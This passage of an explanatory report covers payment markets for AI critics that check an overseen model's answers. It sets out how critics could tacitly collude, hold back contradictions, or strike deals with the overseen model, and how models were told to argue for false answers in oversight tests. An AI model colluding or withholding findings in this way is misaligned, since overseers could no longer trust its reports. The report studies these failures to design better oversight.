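The remedy is to have enough independent information arrive after each critic whose payment depends on the last forecast. The final k participants receive a flat fee, and because the closing time is random, nobody knows in advance who they will be. For critics as reliable as those in the example, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives k = 23. When that many critics follow a liar, the lie changes the last forecast too little to earn back what it costs.

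This protection is expensive. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest setting α to 1/(T + k) if overseers want to pay about T critics by their forecasts. With T = 20 and k = 23, a market would collect 43 forecasts on average. Each critic would have a 42% chance of receiving only the flat fee, regardless of the quality of its work.

The proof assumes that critics are rational, care only about their average payment and share a common prior. Each critic's information must be neither almost worthless nor almost conclusive. The critics' information must also be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once you know whether the answers conflict, learning one critic's finding doesn't help you predict another's.

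Copies of one model would violate this last condition. If three identical critics raise the same false alarm, the forecast rises from 20% to 60%, then 90%, then 98%. The forecast should have stayed at 60% after the first report, because the other two contain no new information. Srinivasan and colleagues add that the condition may fail when gathering information takes effort, and they consider empirical tests the most important next step.

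### A price with nothing behind it

A simpler market of this kind closes at a random time and pays the closing price. Lehmann objects that it is a bubble without a fundamental value. No outcome settles the bets, so a trader who corrects a wrong price profits only if later traders agree.

Srinivasan and colleagues' market can fail in the same way. Suppose the first critic moves the forecast from 20% to 99% without reading the answers, and every later critic repeats 99%. The first critic earns 1.54, more than the honest critic earns in the corrosion example. A later critic who honestly reports 20% loses 1.54 if the others return the forecast to 99%.

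Srinivasan and colleagues' paper predates Lehmann's review but contains a partial answer. They argue that the last forecaster, who has seen many independent contributions, is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. They concede that everyone repeating one forecast is also an equilibrium, but point out that all except the first participant then earn nothing from their forecasts, less than they would earn by being honest. Critics therefore have a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium, though no single critic can bring it about. They also suggest the option of ending the market with k trusted forecasters, which would give it an outside reference point.

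Some experimental evidence supports such an anchor. In a 2021 study by Karger and colleagues that Lehmann describes, 1,284 people made forecasts under different payment rules. Some earned more for predicting what a separate team of very accurate forecasters would say. They forecast significantly more accurately than people without such an incentive, and only slightly less accurately than people scored on real outcomes. Lehmann suggests that participants may have treated the expert team as a close substitute for the truth. Critics who had to predict other critics as fallible as themselves might behave differently.

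Lehmann reviews more than 25 of these mechanisms and concludes that few have had a convincing test, partly because people struggle to understand the payments. Understanding may matter less for AI critics, since training can adjust their behaviour even if they don't understand the payment rule. But training could also steer them towards any strategy that increases their payment, including a dishonest one.

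### Evidence and staked disputes

Hossain and colleagues give the market a different anchor by settling it on the collected evidence, as described in the previous section. Overseers can inspect a document or a quotation, which they can't do with a belief. Since evidence that lowers β earns its own payment, a trader who lowers β from β₀ to β₁ and moves the probabilities from q₀ to q can expect a total of:

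β₀ × KL(q, q₀) + (β₀ − β₁) × H(q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, and H is the *entropy*, which measures the new forecast's remaining uncertainty. Suppose a critic raises a forecast from 50% to 60% and supplies evidence that lowers β from 10 to 8. Its expected payment is 0.20 for the forecast and 1.35 for the evidence.

These payments would attract false, irrelevant or repeated evidence, so someone has to filter it. Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to pay traders for checking each other's submissions, but rejected the idea because traders' other interests could bias their checks. A trader who has bet that the answers conflict would approve only evidence of conflict, and one who plans to trade later might reject all evidence, because accepting it lowers β and therefore future payments. The payments for checking could have to be very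 large to outweigh these interests.

They use an AI judge instead, with a way to challenge it:

1. The judge accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and gives its reasons.
2. For a limited time, anyone may bid a deposit, or *stake*, for the right to dispute the decision. The highest bidder wins, with the stake set by a second-price auction.
3. The winner submits a written counter-argument, and the judge decides again with the whole exchange in front of it.
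4. If the judge reverses its decision, the challenger recovers the stake and receives a small reward. Otherwise the market keeps the stake.

The filing rule for critics applies to challenges too. If the reward is a tenth of the stake, a challenge is worthwhile only for someone at least 91% sure that the judge will change its mind, not just that it was wrong. The same judge hears the dispute, so a challenge can correct an oversight but probably not a persistent bias. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a single point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer errors.

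The judge at least has a narrower task than in a debate, since it only checks whether a piece of evidence is relevant, correct and new. The method has not yet been tested on traders with real money at stake, and Hossain and colleagues say that making it robust enough for such traders is a substantial problem.

### Adapting the designs to contradictions

All three designs could settle whether two passages conflict, but none searches for contradictions or measures how serious they are. Overseers would still need critics to file claims, and a measure such as the guaranteed profit to set the payment.

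Peer prediction would need the largest change, because it pays nothing for a discovery that no other critic can make. Suppose only one critic understands metallurgy, and the other says "yes" to 10% of pairs regardless of whether they conflict. The first critic's report doesn't help predict the second's, so honest and false reports both earn zero. Rare contradictions are a problem even when the critics are equally skilled. If 2% of pairs conflict instead of 20%, the average payment for honesty in the earlier example falls from 0.028 to 0.0011, which may not cover the cost of reading the answers.

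Overseers could solve both problems by separating the search from the checking. One critic searches freely and files a claim quoting the passages it considers contradictory. Several others then report whether those passages conflict, and overseers use peer prediction to compare their reports. A critic that would never have noticed the problem with the joints may still recognise it when shown the sentences. Real contradictions should also be more common among filed claims than among random pairs. Overseers would pay or penalise the first critic based on the checkers' combined verdict.

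The checkers should see the quoted answers in context but not the finder's argument. A persuasive argument could sway all of them the same way, and their reports would then predict each other well even if the claim were false. They also need to work separately and have no stake in the finder's payment. The scorer needs regular updates so that it stops rewarding "yes" if checkers begin to approve everything.

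A self-resolving market could replace the checkers if its participants came from different model families and examined the passages themselves. Trusted reviewers at the end would anchor the price, but paying at least 23 of them for every claim would cost too much for minor disputes, such as those about paint. Overseers could use the market only for claims about safety, or appoint reviewers for a random share of claims without telling critics which ones. They could also use the market to forecast whether the bridge will fail, which would give critics a reason to challenge answers that are consistent but wrong.

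Evidence markets already accept evidence of contradiction, such as quotations and replies from cross-examined copies. But their settlement rule counts every accepted piece of evidence equally, and that would have to change. A single reply in which a copy of the overseen model admits that its first answer included the joints may settle the dispute, but nine vague remarks about routine maintenance would outweigh it. Overseers would have to weight each piece by how much it bears on the claim, and the AI judge would then be making much of the decision that the market was meant to make.

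## Preventing collusion and shared blind spots

Every payment scheme so far relies on competition, because if one critic leaves something out, another can earn a reward by filing it. Suppose ten critics have found 50 contradictions in the bridge model's answers. If they file all 50 at once, the developer retrains the model and they find little next month, but if they file five a month, they have ten months of income. This is *collusion*, in which critics act together for reward at the overseers' expense, even if they never communicate.

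A critic can also collude with the overseen model. For example, the model could leave an obvious contradiction about paint in every batch so that the critic gets paid for reporting it, and in return the critic could choose not to report a serious contradiction about the joints.

Or the critics may all have learned from the same handbooks that this grade of steel resists salt, so none of them sees anything odd in the corrosion answers. This is a *shared blind spot*. Nobody profits from it, so making collusion unprofitable will not fix it. But all of these cases look the same to the overseers, who receive few serious claims in each.

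### When holding back pays

Suppose n critics share a steady reward of R per round by holding back contradictions, so that each receives R/n. Any of them could stop holding back and take the whole R in a single round. The others would then report every contradiction as soon as they found it. Assume for simplicity that this competition reduces later rewards to zero.

What a critic does depends on its *discount factor*, δ, the weight it gives to a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Loyalty is worth R/n + δR/n + δ²R/n and so on, which adds up to (R/n)/(1 − δ). The critic stays loyal only if:

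(R/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ R, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two critics need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and ten need at least 0.9. If the critics value all rounds equally but the market has only a probability δ of continuing after each one, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which must be at least the number of critics.

A defector may gain much more than one round's reward, because it can file the contradictions that the group has withheld. If two critics have withheld contradictions worth ten rounds of rewards, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.95, instead of 0.5, to keep colluding. Collusion therefore becomes harder to sustain as withheld contradictions accumulate, unless retraining removes them first.

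Critics won't necessarily collude when the condition is met, because filing everything at once is also a stable outcome, and they would still have to find the collusive arrangement by chance.

### Copies of one model

The condition assumes that each critic decides independently. Ten copies of one model will tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a copy that considers breaking from the collusion can expect the other nine to do the same. It therefore has no prospect of winning the whole R. The copies can collude without patience or a threat of punishment, and the formula should treat them as a single critic, with a threshold of 0. A market with five copies each of two models has a threshold closer to 0.5 than to 0.9.

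Developers who train copies of a critic against each other should reward each copy separately, one round at a time. Suppose one copy happens to file a contradiction that the others hold back. If training compares each copy's reward with the average, it reinforces filing, and all the copies become more likely to file because they share everything they learn. If every copy instead receives the group's total reward, the copy that files early gets nothing extra, and training that also counts later rounds would favour holding back.

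### A deal with the overseen model

In the example about paint, two 60% answers earn the critic 0.041 per round. If overseers weight safety 100 times as heavily, a contradiction of the same size about the joints would earn 4.1. A critic who reports the contradiction about the joints collects both payments that round but loses the income from paint afterwards. Keeping quiet about the joints is therefore more profitable only if the critic's discount factor is at least 0.99. If both subjects paid the same, a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough, so giving important questions more weight also makes critics more expensive to buy off.

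Whether the model gains from colluding depends on how training penalises it. If overseers pay critics for every contradiction but penalise the model only for serious ones, the errors about paint don't reduce its reward, and it will supply them. If training deducts each payment in full from the model's reward, the model loses whatever the critic gains, so no arrangement can benefit both unless they weigh future rewards differently. Kenton and colleagues' debate training was zero-sum in this way.

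When one company owns both models, or both learn from their combined reward, the stronger model's deduction for a contradiction must exactly match the critic's payment for finding it. If training deducts only 0.03 but pays the critic 0.041, the pair gains 0.011 each time the stronger model plants a contradiction for the critic to find.

### What pricing programs learned by themselves

Economists have studied collusion without agreement for longer than AI safety researchers have. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that continually updates its estimate of what each action earns in each situation. The programs chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round's prices and could not communicate. The researchers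 ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and normally stopped a session once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

With a discount factor of 0.95, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The programs had learned to punish each other's price cuts by charging low prices for a while, after which both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with three or four competitors but remained substantial.

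As the theory predicts, the programs gained little when they were impatient or had no memory. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 points of that. The theoretical threshold for this market was about 0.4 rather than 0.5, partly because the two products differed, so a price cut did not win every customer. Critics are in a similar position because a defector will seldom have found every contradiction its rivals are holding back.

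These programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 rounds on average in a typical setting. Language models can be much quicker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in runs of 300 rounds. The models reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went, partly because the models tried to avoid starting a price war. An overseer could therefore accidentally make collusion more likely by including a phrase about long-term earnings in the critics' prompt.

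Trading on private information is closer to what critics do. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulated traders each had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. They learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. Some did this through punishment triggered by the market price. Others did it without punishment. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program permanently stopped making such trades, and because all the programs learned in the same way, they all became cautious. Critics could likewise stop reporting contradictions after a few unlucky penalties for rejected claims.

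In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because he argues that it means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". Calvano and colleagues don't count high prices alone as collusion, but they do count a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices high, whether or not anyone agreed to it. Their distinction is more useful for overseers, who can disrupt a punishment scheme only if one exists.

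*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two further patterns that would apply to critics. In a 2024 study, firms run by language models with lasting memory divided several products between them without communicating directly. If one critic took the safety answers and another the cost estimates, each could leave out contradictions without a rival reporting them. In a 2026 study, shopping platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. An overseen model and a critic could exploit a judge's biases in the same way if the model learned to make the kind of mistake that the judge most readily confirms and the critic learned to look for it.

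### Waiting for a rival to go first

Even critics who don't collude may delay reporting their findings. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Yiling Chen and colleagues, 2010) analyses this kind of delay among traders in markets that use Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule. The rule rewards honesty in a single trade, but a trader who can trade again may prefer to wait.

Suppose the joints will corrode only if the drains block and the seals also fail. Each has an independent 50% chance, so the market opens at 25%. One critic knows that the drains will block, and another knows whether the seals will fail. If the first critic reports straight away, it moves the price to 50% and can expect to earn 0.14. If it waits for the other's report, the price will be either 50% or 0. At 50%, it can raise the price to 100% and earn 0.69, so it earns 0.35 on average by waiting. The other critic can make the same calculation,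 so each has a reason to let the other report first.

Whether critics hold back findings depends on how those findings fit together. Chen and colleagues prove that critics report honestly and at once if their findings are separate pieces of evidence about the same fact, like two inspections of one joint. Each report then leaves less for the next one to add. If the findings are instead independent facts that have to be combined, as with the drains and seals, and trading has no fixed end, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite time.

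One proposal is to shrink the payments as time passes. In one example, the critic stops waiting if the payments fall by about 60% before its next turn. Such a steep cut would also punish critics for contradictions that take a long time to find, so overseers would have to hold off reducing payments for each batch of answers until critics have had time to search it properly.

### Errors that critics share

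Collusion at least leaves someone who knows about the contradiction. When every critic misses it, adding more critics may not help.

Suppose each critic misses 40% of contradictions. If their misses were independent, five critics together would miss only about 1%. But suppose a fifth of all contradictions fall in a blind spot that all the critics share, and each critic independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall, but five together miss about 20%, and so would a hundred. Adding one critic whose misses are independent of theirs would help more than adding 95 with the same blind spot. Even if it caught only 30% of contradictions, it would reduce the share that everyone misses to about 14%.

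Real models are closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. The paper also reports that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

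Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and uses the models' probabilities. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. This is a problem for a market that recruits the most capable critics, because the critics who are best at spotting a stronger model's errors may also be the most likely to share them.

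A model's preference for its own output could add to the problem if the critic is a copy or close relative of the model it checks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The models preferred their own output to better human work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are its own, or because it can't do the task well enough to recognise a better answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these causes by comparing each judge's choices about its own answers with its choices about those of another model of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this correction reduced the self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B from 54.1% to 20.0% and eliminated that of a small Llama model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice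 test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether 20 models favoured their own answers. They gave the models pairs of answers that two other AI models had rated as equally good, and showed each pair in both orders. They compared how often a model chose its own answer both times with how often it chose a given answer by another model. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for a given answer by another model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%.

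More capable models were not reliably fairer. A score near zero can also mislead. For example, Llama-3.2-3B picked the given answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, which suggests it was responding to the order rather than the answers. Overseers would need to test each critic separately, because one that favours its own kind of answer may overlook contradictions in a related model's answers, and one with the opposite bias may file false claims. Asking judges to compare the answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and logic, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

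The bias can extend to other models in the same family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that judges handling both images and text showed a preference within the Qwen family in 9 of 12 pairings of different models.

### Which remedy stops which failure

No published experiment has tried these remedies on a critic market. The table shows what the theory and the evidence above suggest.

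| Remedy | Critics holding back | Deal with the overseen model | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Works if newcomers are able enough | Works if newcomers are able enough | Works only if newcomers differ from existing critics |
| Different developers and training data | Separates the choices of copies, but allows punishment schemes | Helps if the overseen model is also unrelated | Helps, but less among the most accurate models |
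| Charging payments to the overseen model | No direct effect | Removes the joint profit | No effect |
| Hidden identities | Weak unless claims are hidden too | Helps if critics can't recognise the model | Reduces favouritism, not ignorance |
| Random matching | Works against separate critics, not copies | Makes easy income less regular | Helps only if the pool is varied |
| Stakes and lasting identities | Deter collusion that someone can prove | Deter collusion that someone can prove | No effect |

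Open entry makes a tacit agreement among critics to hold back reports less likely to last. Suppose critics have a discount factor of 0.95, and each round a newcomer may arrive and report every contradiction it finds. With ten critics, a 6% chance of this happening is enough to make breaking the agreement more profitable than keeping it. With two critics, the chance has to be about 47%. A newcomer might also join the agreement instead of ending it, or might be an existing critic under another name. Open entry will change little if only two companies can build a critic good enough to find faults in the overseen model's answers.

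Using critics from different developers makes it reasonable again to assume that each critic decides for itself. But Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned separately and still colluded, even when their costs or the demand for their products differed. Separate training therefore addresses collusion that arises because critics are copies of one model, but not collusion that arises because they value future rewards. To reduce shared blind spots, overseers should look for critics that fail on different questions, which may mean choosing a weaker model with unusual training data over a fourth excellent one. Models from different developers may still share blind spots if they were trained on much the same text or on each other's outputs.

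Charging the overseen model gives it more reason to answer vaguely or put its probabilities at 50%, because it now loses whenever a judge wrongly upholds a critic's claim. The charge also gives it a new incentive to keep critics from speaking up.

To protect defectors from retaliation, overseers would have to hide critics' claims as well as their names. Otherwise, as soon as anyone files the hoarded contradictions, the others can see that the arrangement is over and start competing, even if they don't know who defected. If overseers kept all claims and payments secret for five rounds, a defector could take the full reward five times before anyone reacted, and two critics would need a discount factor of 0.87 instead of 0.5 to keep colluding. For ten critics, the figure rises from 0.9 to 0.98. However, critics would waste effort on contradictions that others had already claimed, and nobody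 could build on a rival's finding.

Hiding which model wrote an answer could reduce favouritism. But Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise their own text, so removing the label may not be enough. Another model could first rewrite the answers in a neutral style, but this might add contradictions or remove real ones.

Randomly matching critics makes it harder for them to punish a rival who stops colluding. If overseers draw pairs at random from a pool of 20 critics, a critic has a 1 in 19 chance of meeting the same rival in the next round. If critics retaliate only against the rival who betrayed them, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the same as if all 20 competed in one market. This protection weakens if a betrayed critic stops cooperating with everyone, because retaliation then spreads through the pool and reaches the defector sooner.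 Random matching offers no protection when all the critics are copies of one model, because each critic always faces the same model.

A cheaper option is to give critics no memory of earlier rounds and reward each round separately in training. Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that such critics would have little chance to sustain a scheme for punishing those that stop colluding. But a critic without memory can't learn where a particular model tends to contradict itself. The companies that own the critics would also still remember past rounds, so they could collude themselves.

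*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader set of safeguards for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Every agent would have a permanent, unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. It would build a reputation and put down a stake before taking on important tasks, and it would lose the stake if an independent AI overseer confirmed that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Software would search the record of transactions for suspicious patterns, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when something looked wrong. Participants would not learn how the monitoring works. The paper presents a framework and reports no experiments.

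Critics can have permanent identities and still be anonymous to their rivals if overseers know who owns each critic and rivals see only a temporary number. This would stop a critic from entering under several names, and would show overseers when one company owns nine of their ten critics. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a fee for submitting information that repeats what is already on file. In a critic market, this would give critics another reason to file early, since repeating an earlier submission would cost them money.

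Stakes are harder to apply because a critic that stays silent leaves no suspicious transaction. Punishing silence whenever a contradiction later comes to light would also punish critics that honestly missed it. Collusion is notoriously hard to detect from market outcomes, as Calvano and colleagues note, even though market prices are public.

Tomašev and colleagues expect their layers of defence to work together if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. An AI overseer from the same family as the critics would break that condition, because it could share their blind spot about steel and see nothing wrong when they report no error. Overseers could avoid this problem by planting some of the errors themselves, since they would then know which of those the critics had failed to report.

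## Testing the market with known errors

Overseers need some trusted answers to plant errors, but far fewer than they would need to check everything the model writes. They can use the same answers for *spot checks*, comparing randomly chosen reports with a trusted answer to find out whether critics are honest. They can also run the whole market on questions whose answers only they know, and see whether true answers earn more than false ones.

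### Planting errors

Overseers can plant an error by altering one sentence in a consistent batch of answers about the bridge, so that it has four piers in one answer and five in another. They mix this batch in with the real ones and pay critics for finding the error as usual, but do not penalise the overseen model for it. The share of planted errors that critics report then estimates the share of real errors they find, provided the two are equally hard to spot.

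That condition is hard to meet. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The models found almost all of the first set, so Litvak began deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measurement. The best of 11 systems found 71 of the new errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One paper had lost its statement that it reported every measure the researchers took, and no system flagged the omission. Critics who look for contradictions may be just as poor at noticing omissions, such as a load calculation that leaves out wind.

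With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 71% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between critics mean little. Large differences between types of error are more useful. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 subtle, clear or blatant errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A subtle numerical error changed a second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. The researchers spread the errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy had unnaturally many. They also kept a clean copy to measure the false alarm rate, which stayed below 10% for most systems.

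With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. The researchers' own system, which had to fetch and read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the misreported citations in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7%. A critic that does badly on one type of planted error may therefore need a tool or better instructions rather than a larger reward.

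Overseers should also record which fault the critic names. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on their flaws. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o told flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as Claude Opus 4, but was worse at identifying the flaw. In the hardest test, models read arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them and human experts in 26%, perhaps because the experts often disagreed about the fault. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current critics may do better, but a critic's report should still count as a catch only if it cites the altered sentence.

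If no critic reports a planted error, the critics may have missed it or withheld it. To find out which, overseers can show the same answers to a fresh copy of each critic that has no memory of earlier rounds and is rewarded only for this batch. If the copy reports the error, the original probably withheld it. If the copy doesn't report it either, the critic is more likely unable to detect it, unless training has made the critic withhold errors habitually.

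Catch rates also give a rough count of the real errors. Litvak suggests dividing the number of real errors found of each type by the catch rate for that type. If critics catch 80% of planted arithmetic errors and report 40 real ones, there are probably about 50. If they catch 10% of planted omissions and report five real ones, there are also probably about 50, and the critics have missed about 45 of them. The method gives no figure for a type that no critic ever catches. It also assumes that planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones, but OpenAI's code critic did better on planted bugs than on natural ones.

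### What both critics miss

Overseers can estimate how many errors remain without planting any. Suppose one critic finds 40 errors in a set of answers and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second critic has found 12 of the first critic's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the errors, there are 100 in total, since 30 is 30% of 100. Together the critics have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, which would leave 42 still to find.

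In general, let a and b be the numbers of errors that the two critics find, and c the number that both find. If there are N errors and the critics find each one independently, with probabilities p and q, then a ≈ pN, b ≈ qN and c ≈ pqN. Combining these gives:

N ≈ ab/c

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for proofreaders in 1975. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that its estimate is usually close to the true number when there are many errors and the proofreaders work independently. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the same calculation to a study of migrating fish in 1896 and a count of waterfowl in 1930. With numbers as small as those in the example, chance alone leaves a range of about 65 to 130 errors, even if the critics are independent.

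Critics who resemble each other cause a more serious problem. Suppose shared training data raises the overlap from 12 to 24. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30/24 = 50. The critics have found 46 different errors, so only 4 seem to remain. If there are really 100 errors, 54 remain.

Litvak's results suggest that real systems are far from independent. If all the errors had been equally hard and the 11 systems had missed them independently, there would have been about a 1.5% chance of any error getting past all of them, but seven did. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared three sets of reviews written with different models. Of the paragraphs criticised in at least one set, 32% were criticised in all three, though possibly for different problems.

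False claims push the estimate up, because two critics seldom invent the same error. If ten of each critic's finds are false and none of these overlap, the genuine finds are 30 and 20, and the estimate should be 30 × 20/12 = 50 instead of 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where mistakes in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Overseers should therefore count only claims that have passed a careful check. Specialisation also inflates the estimate. If one critic reads mostly the safety answers and the other mostly the cost estimates, they will have few finds in common however thorough they are.

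Overseers can plant errors to check whether the formula is safe to use. If they plant 100 and it gives an estimate of 50, the critics are too alike, and the formula's estimates of the number of real errors are better read as a minimum.

### Paying by spot check

A critic that catches planted errors may still make false claims elsewhere. *To Err Is Human* (2025) therefore tested an AI checker of research papers in two ways. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to see how many it caught, and had people verify what it flagged in 60 published papers. Overseers of the bridge model could similarly have engineers re-examine a random sample of upheld and rejected claims, spending days on each if necessary. To set the penalty, overseers need to know what share of the claims found to be false the judge had upheld. If the engineers find 200 false claims and the judge upheld 10% of them, the margin of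 error on that share is about four percentage points.

Spot checks can also determine what critics earn. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies students who grade each other's essays. In its simplest scheme, a teaching assistant grades a few essays chosen at random. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a fixed amount for all the others. The researchers had already used a similar system in a large class and reported that it worked well over three years.

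Suppose each critic must report "conflict" or "no conflict" on every pair of passages it receives, so that overseers can check its silences too. Reading carefully costs the critic 1 and raises its chance of passing a check from 0.5 to 0.9. Passing earns 50, and overseers check each report with probability p. Careful work pays if:

50 × p × (0.9 − 0.5) ≥ 1, or p ≥ 5%

When exactly 5% of reports are checked, a careful critic expects 2.25 from the checks, or 1.25 after subtracting its cost of 1, and a careless critic also expects 1.25. Above 5%, careful work earns more whatever the other critics do. With a reward of 500, only 0.5% of reports would need checks, but critics in training might then see too few checks to learn from them.

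The other 95% of reports earn a fixed amount rather than a peer prediction reward, because Gao and colleagues prove that for a wide range of peer prediction schemes, adding them never reduces the number of checks needed and can increase it. This is because critics can all base their reports on something that takes no effort to see. For example, if every critic answers "conflict" whenever the second passage is longer than the first, their reports always match.

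Suppose a matching report earns 10 when there is no check. In the careless group, every critic collects the full 10. A critic who starts to read carefully will match the others only half the time and earn 5 on average, so the checks must make up for this loss as well as for the effort:

50 × p × (0.9 − 0.5) ≥ 1 + 5 × (1 − p), or p ≥ 24%

A less demanding aim is for critics as a group to earn more by reporting honestly than by following the careless habit. If careful critics agree with each other 82% of the time, this still requires checking about 13% of reports. More elaborate schemes pay less for predictable agreement, but which passage is longer varies from pair to pair, so matches based on length look informative. The proof covers schemes that don't require advance knowledge of how critics' reports are related, which excludes the original 2005 version of peer prediction.

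In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that the result depends on careless workers all seeing the same useless signal. In their own model, careless workers answer at random and independently. They rate each peer prediction scheme by the share of tasks that overseers would have to spot check to motivate workers equally well. In a simulation of 50 workers making 60% of their full effort, paying only for agreement motivated workers better than spot checking 60% of the tasks. It was equivalent to checking a far smaller share when everyone made little effort, because reports were then mostly noise. The simulated workers always reported what they saw, so the simulation does not test deliberate lying.

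The right assumption depends on the critics. Copies of one model can easily react to the same irrelevant feature without coordinating, the case Gao and colleagues describe. For critics whose mistakes are independent, peer prediction could save overseers many checks.

### Trials with hidden answers

Honest critics who find most planted errors are no use if the overseen model still earns as much for false answers as for true ones. To test whether it does, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues explain that the judge's accuracy is a misleading measure, because a judge who believes whatever the model says will be right whenever the model argues for the correct answer. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would nearly always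 be right without overseeing anything.

Their alternative is the *agent score difference*. Experimenters run the same oversight method twice, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the first run, and p_F the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the second. Then:

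agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is 0.29. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A judge who believes everything gives 1 in both runs and scores zero.

The researchers tried several methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge did not. The table uses a version of the measure that is based on the Brier score and runs from −2 to 2.

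| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge can question one adviser, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge was much easier to mislead when questioning a single adviser than when working without help. Debate did best, but its lead over the unaided judge was small, and the test used easy problems and a single judge. The models also lied only because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might do it better. In a critic market, overseers would compare the reward the overseen model earns when it answers truthfully with the reward it earns when it tries to mislead, after deductions for contradictions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst results as well as the average, because one dangerous answer about the bridge could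 matter more than a hundred harmless ones.

Without a comparison like this, people's trust in a model can be mistaken for successful oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they did not, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This suggests that many of them answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

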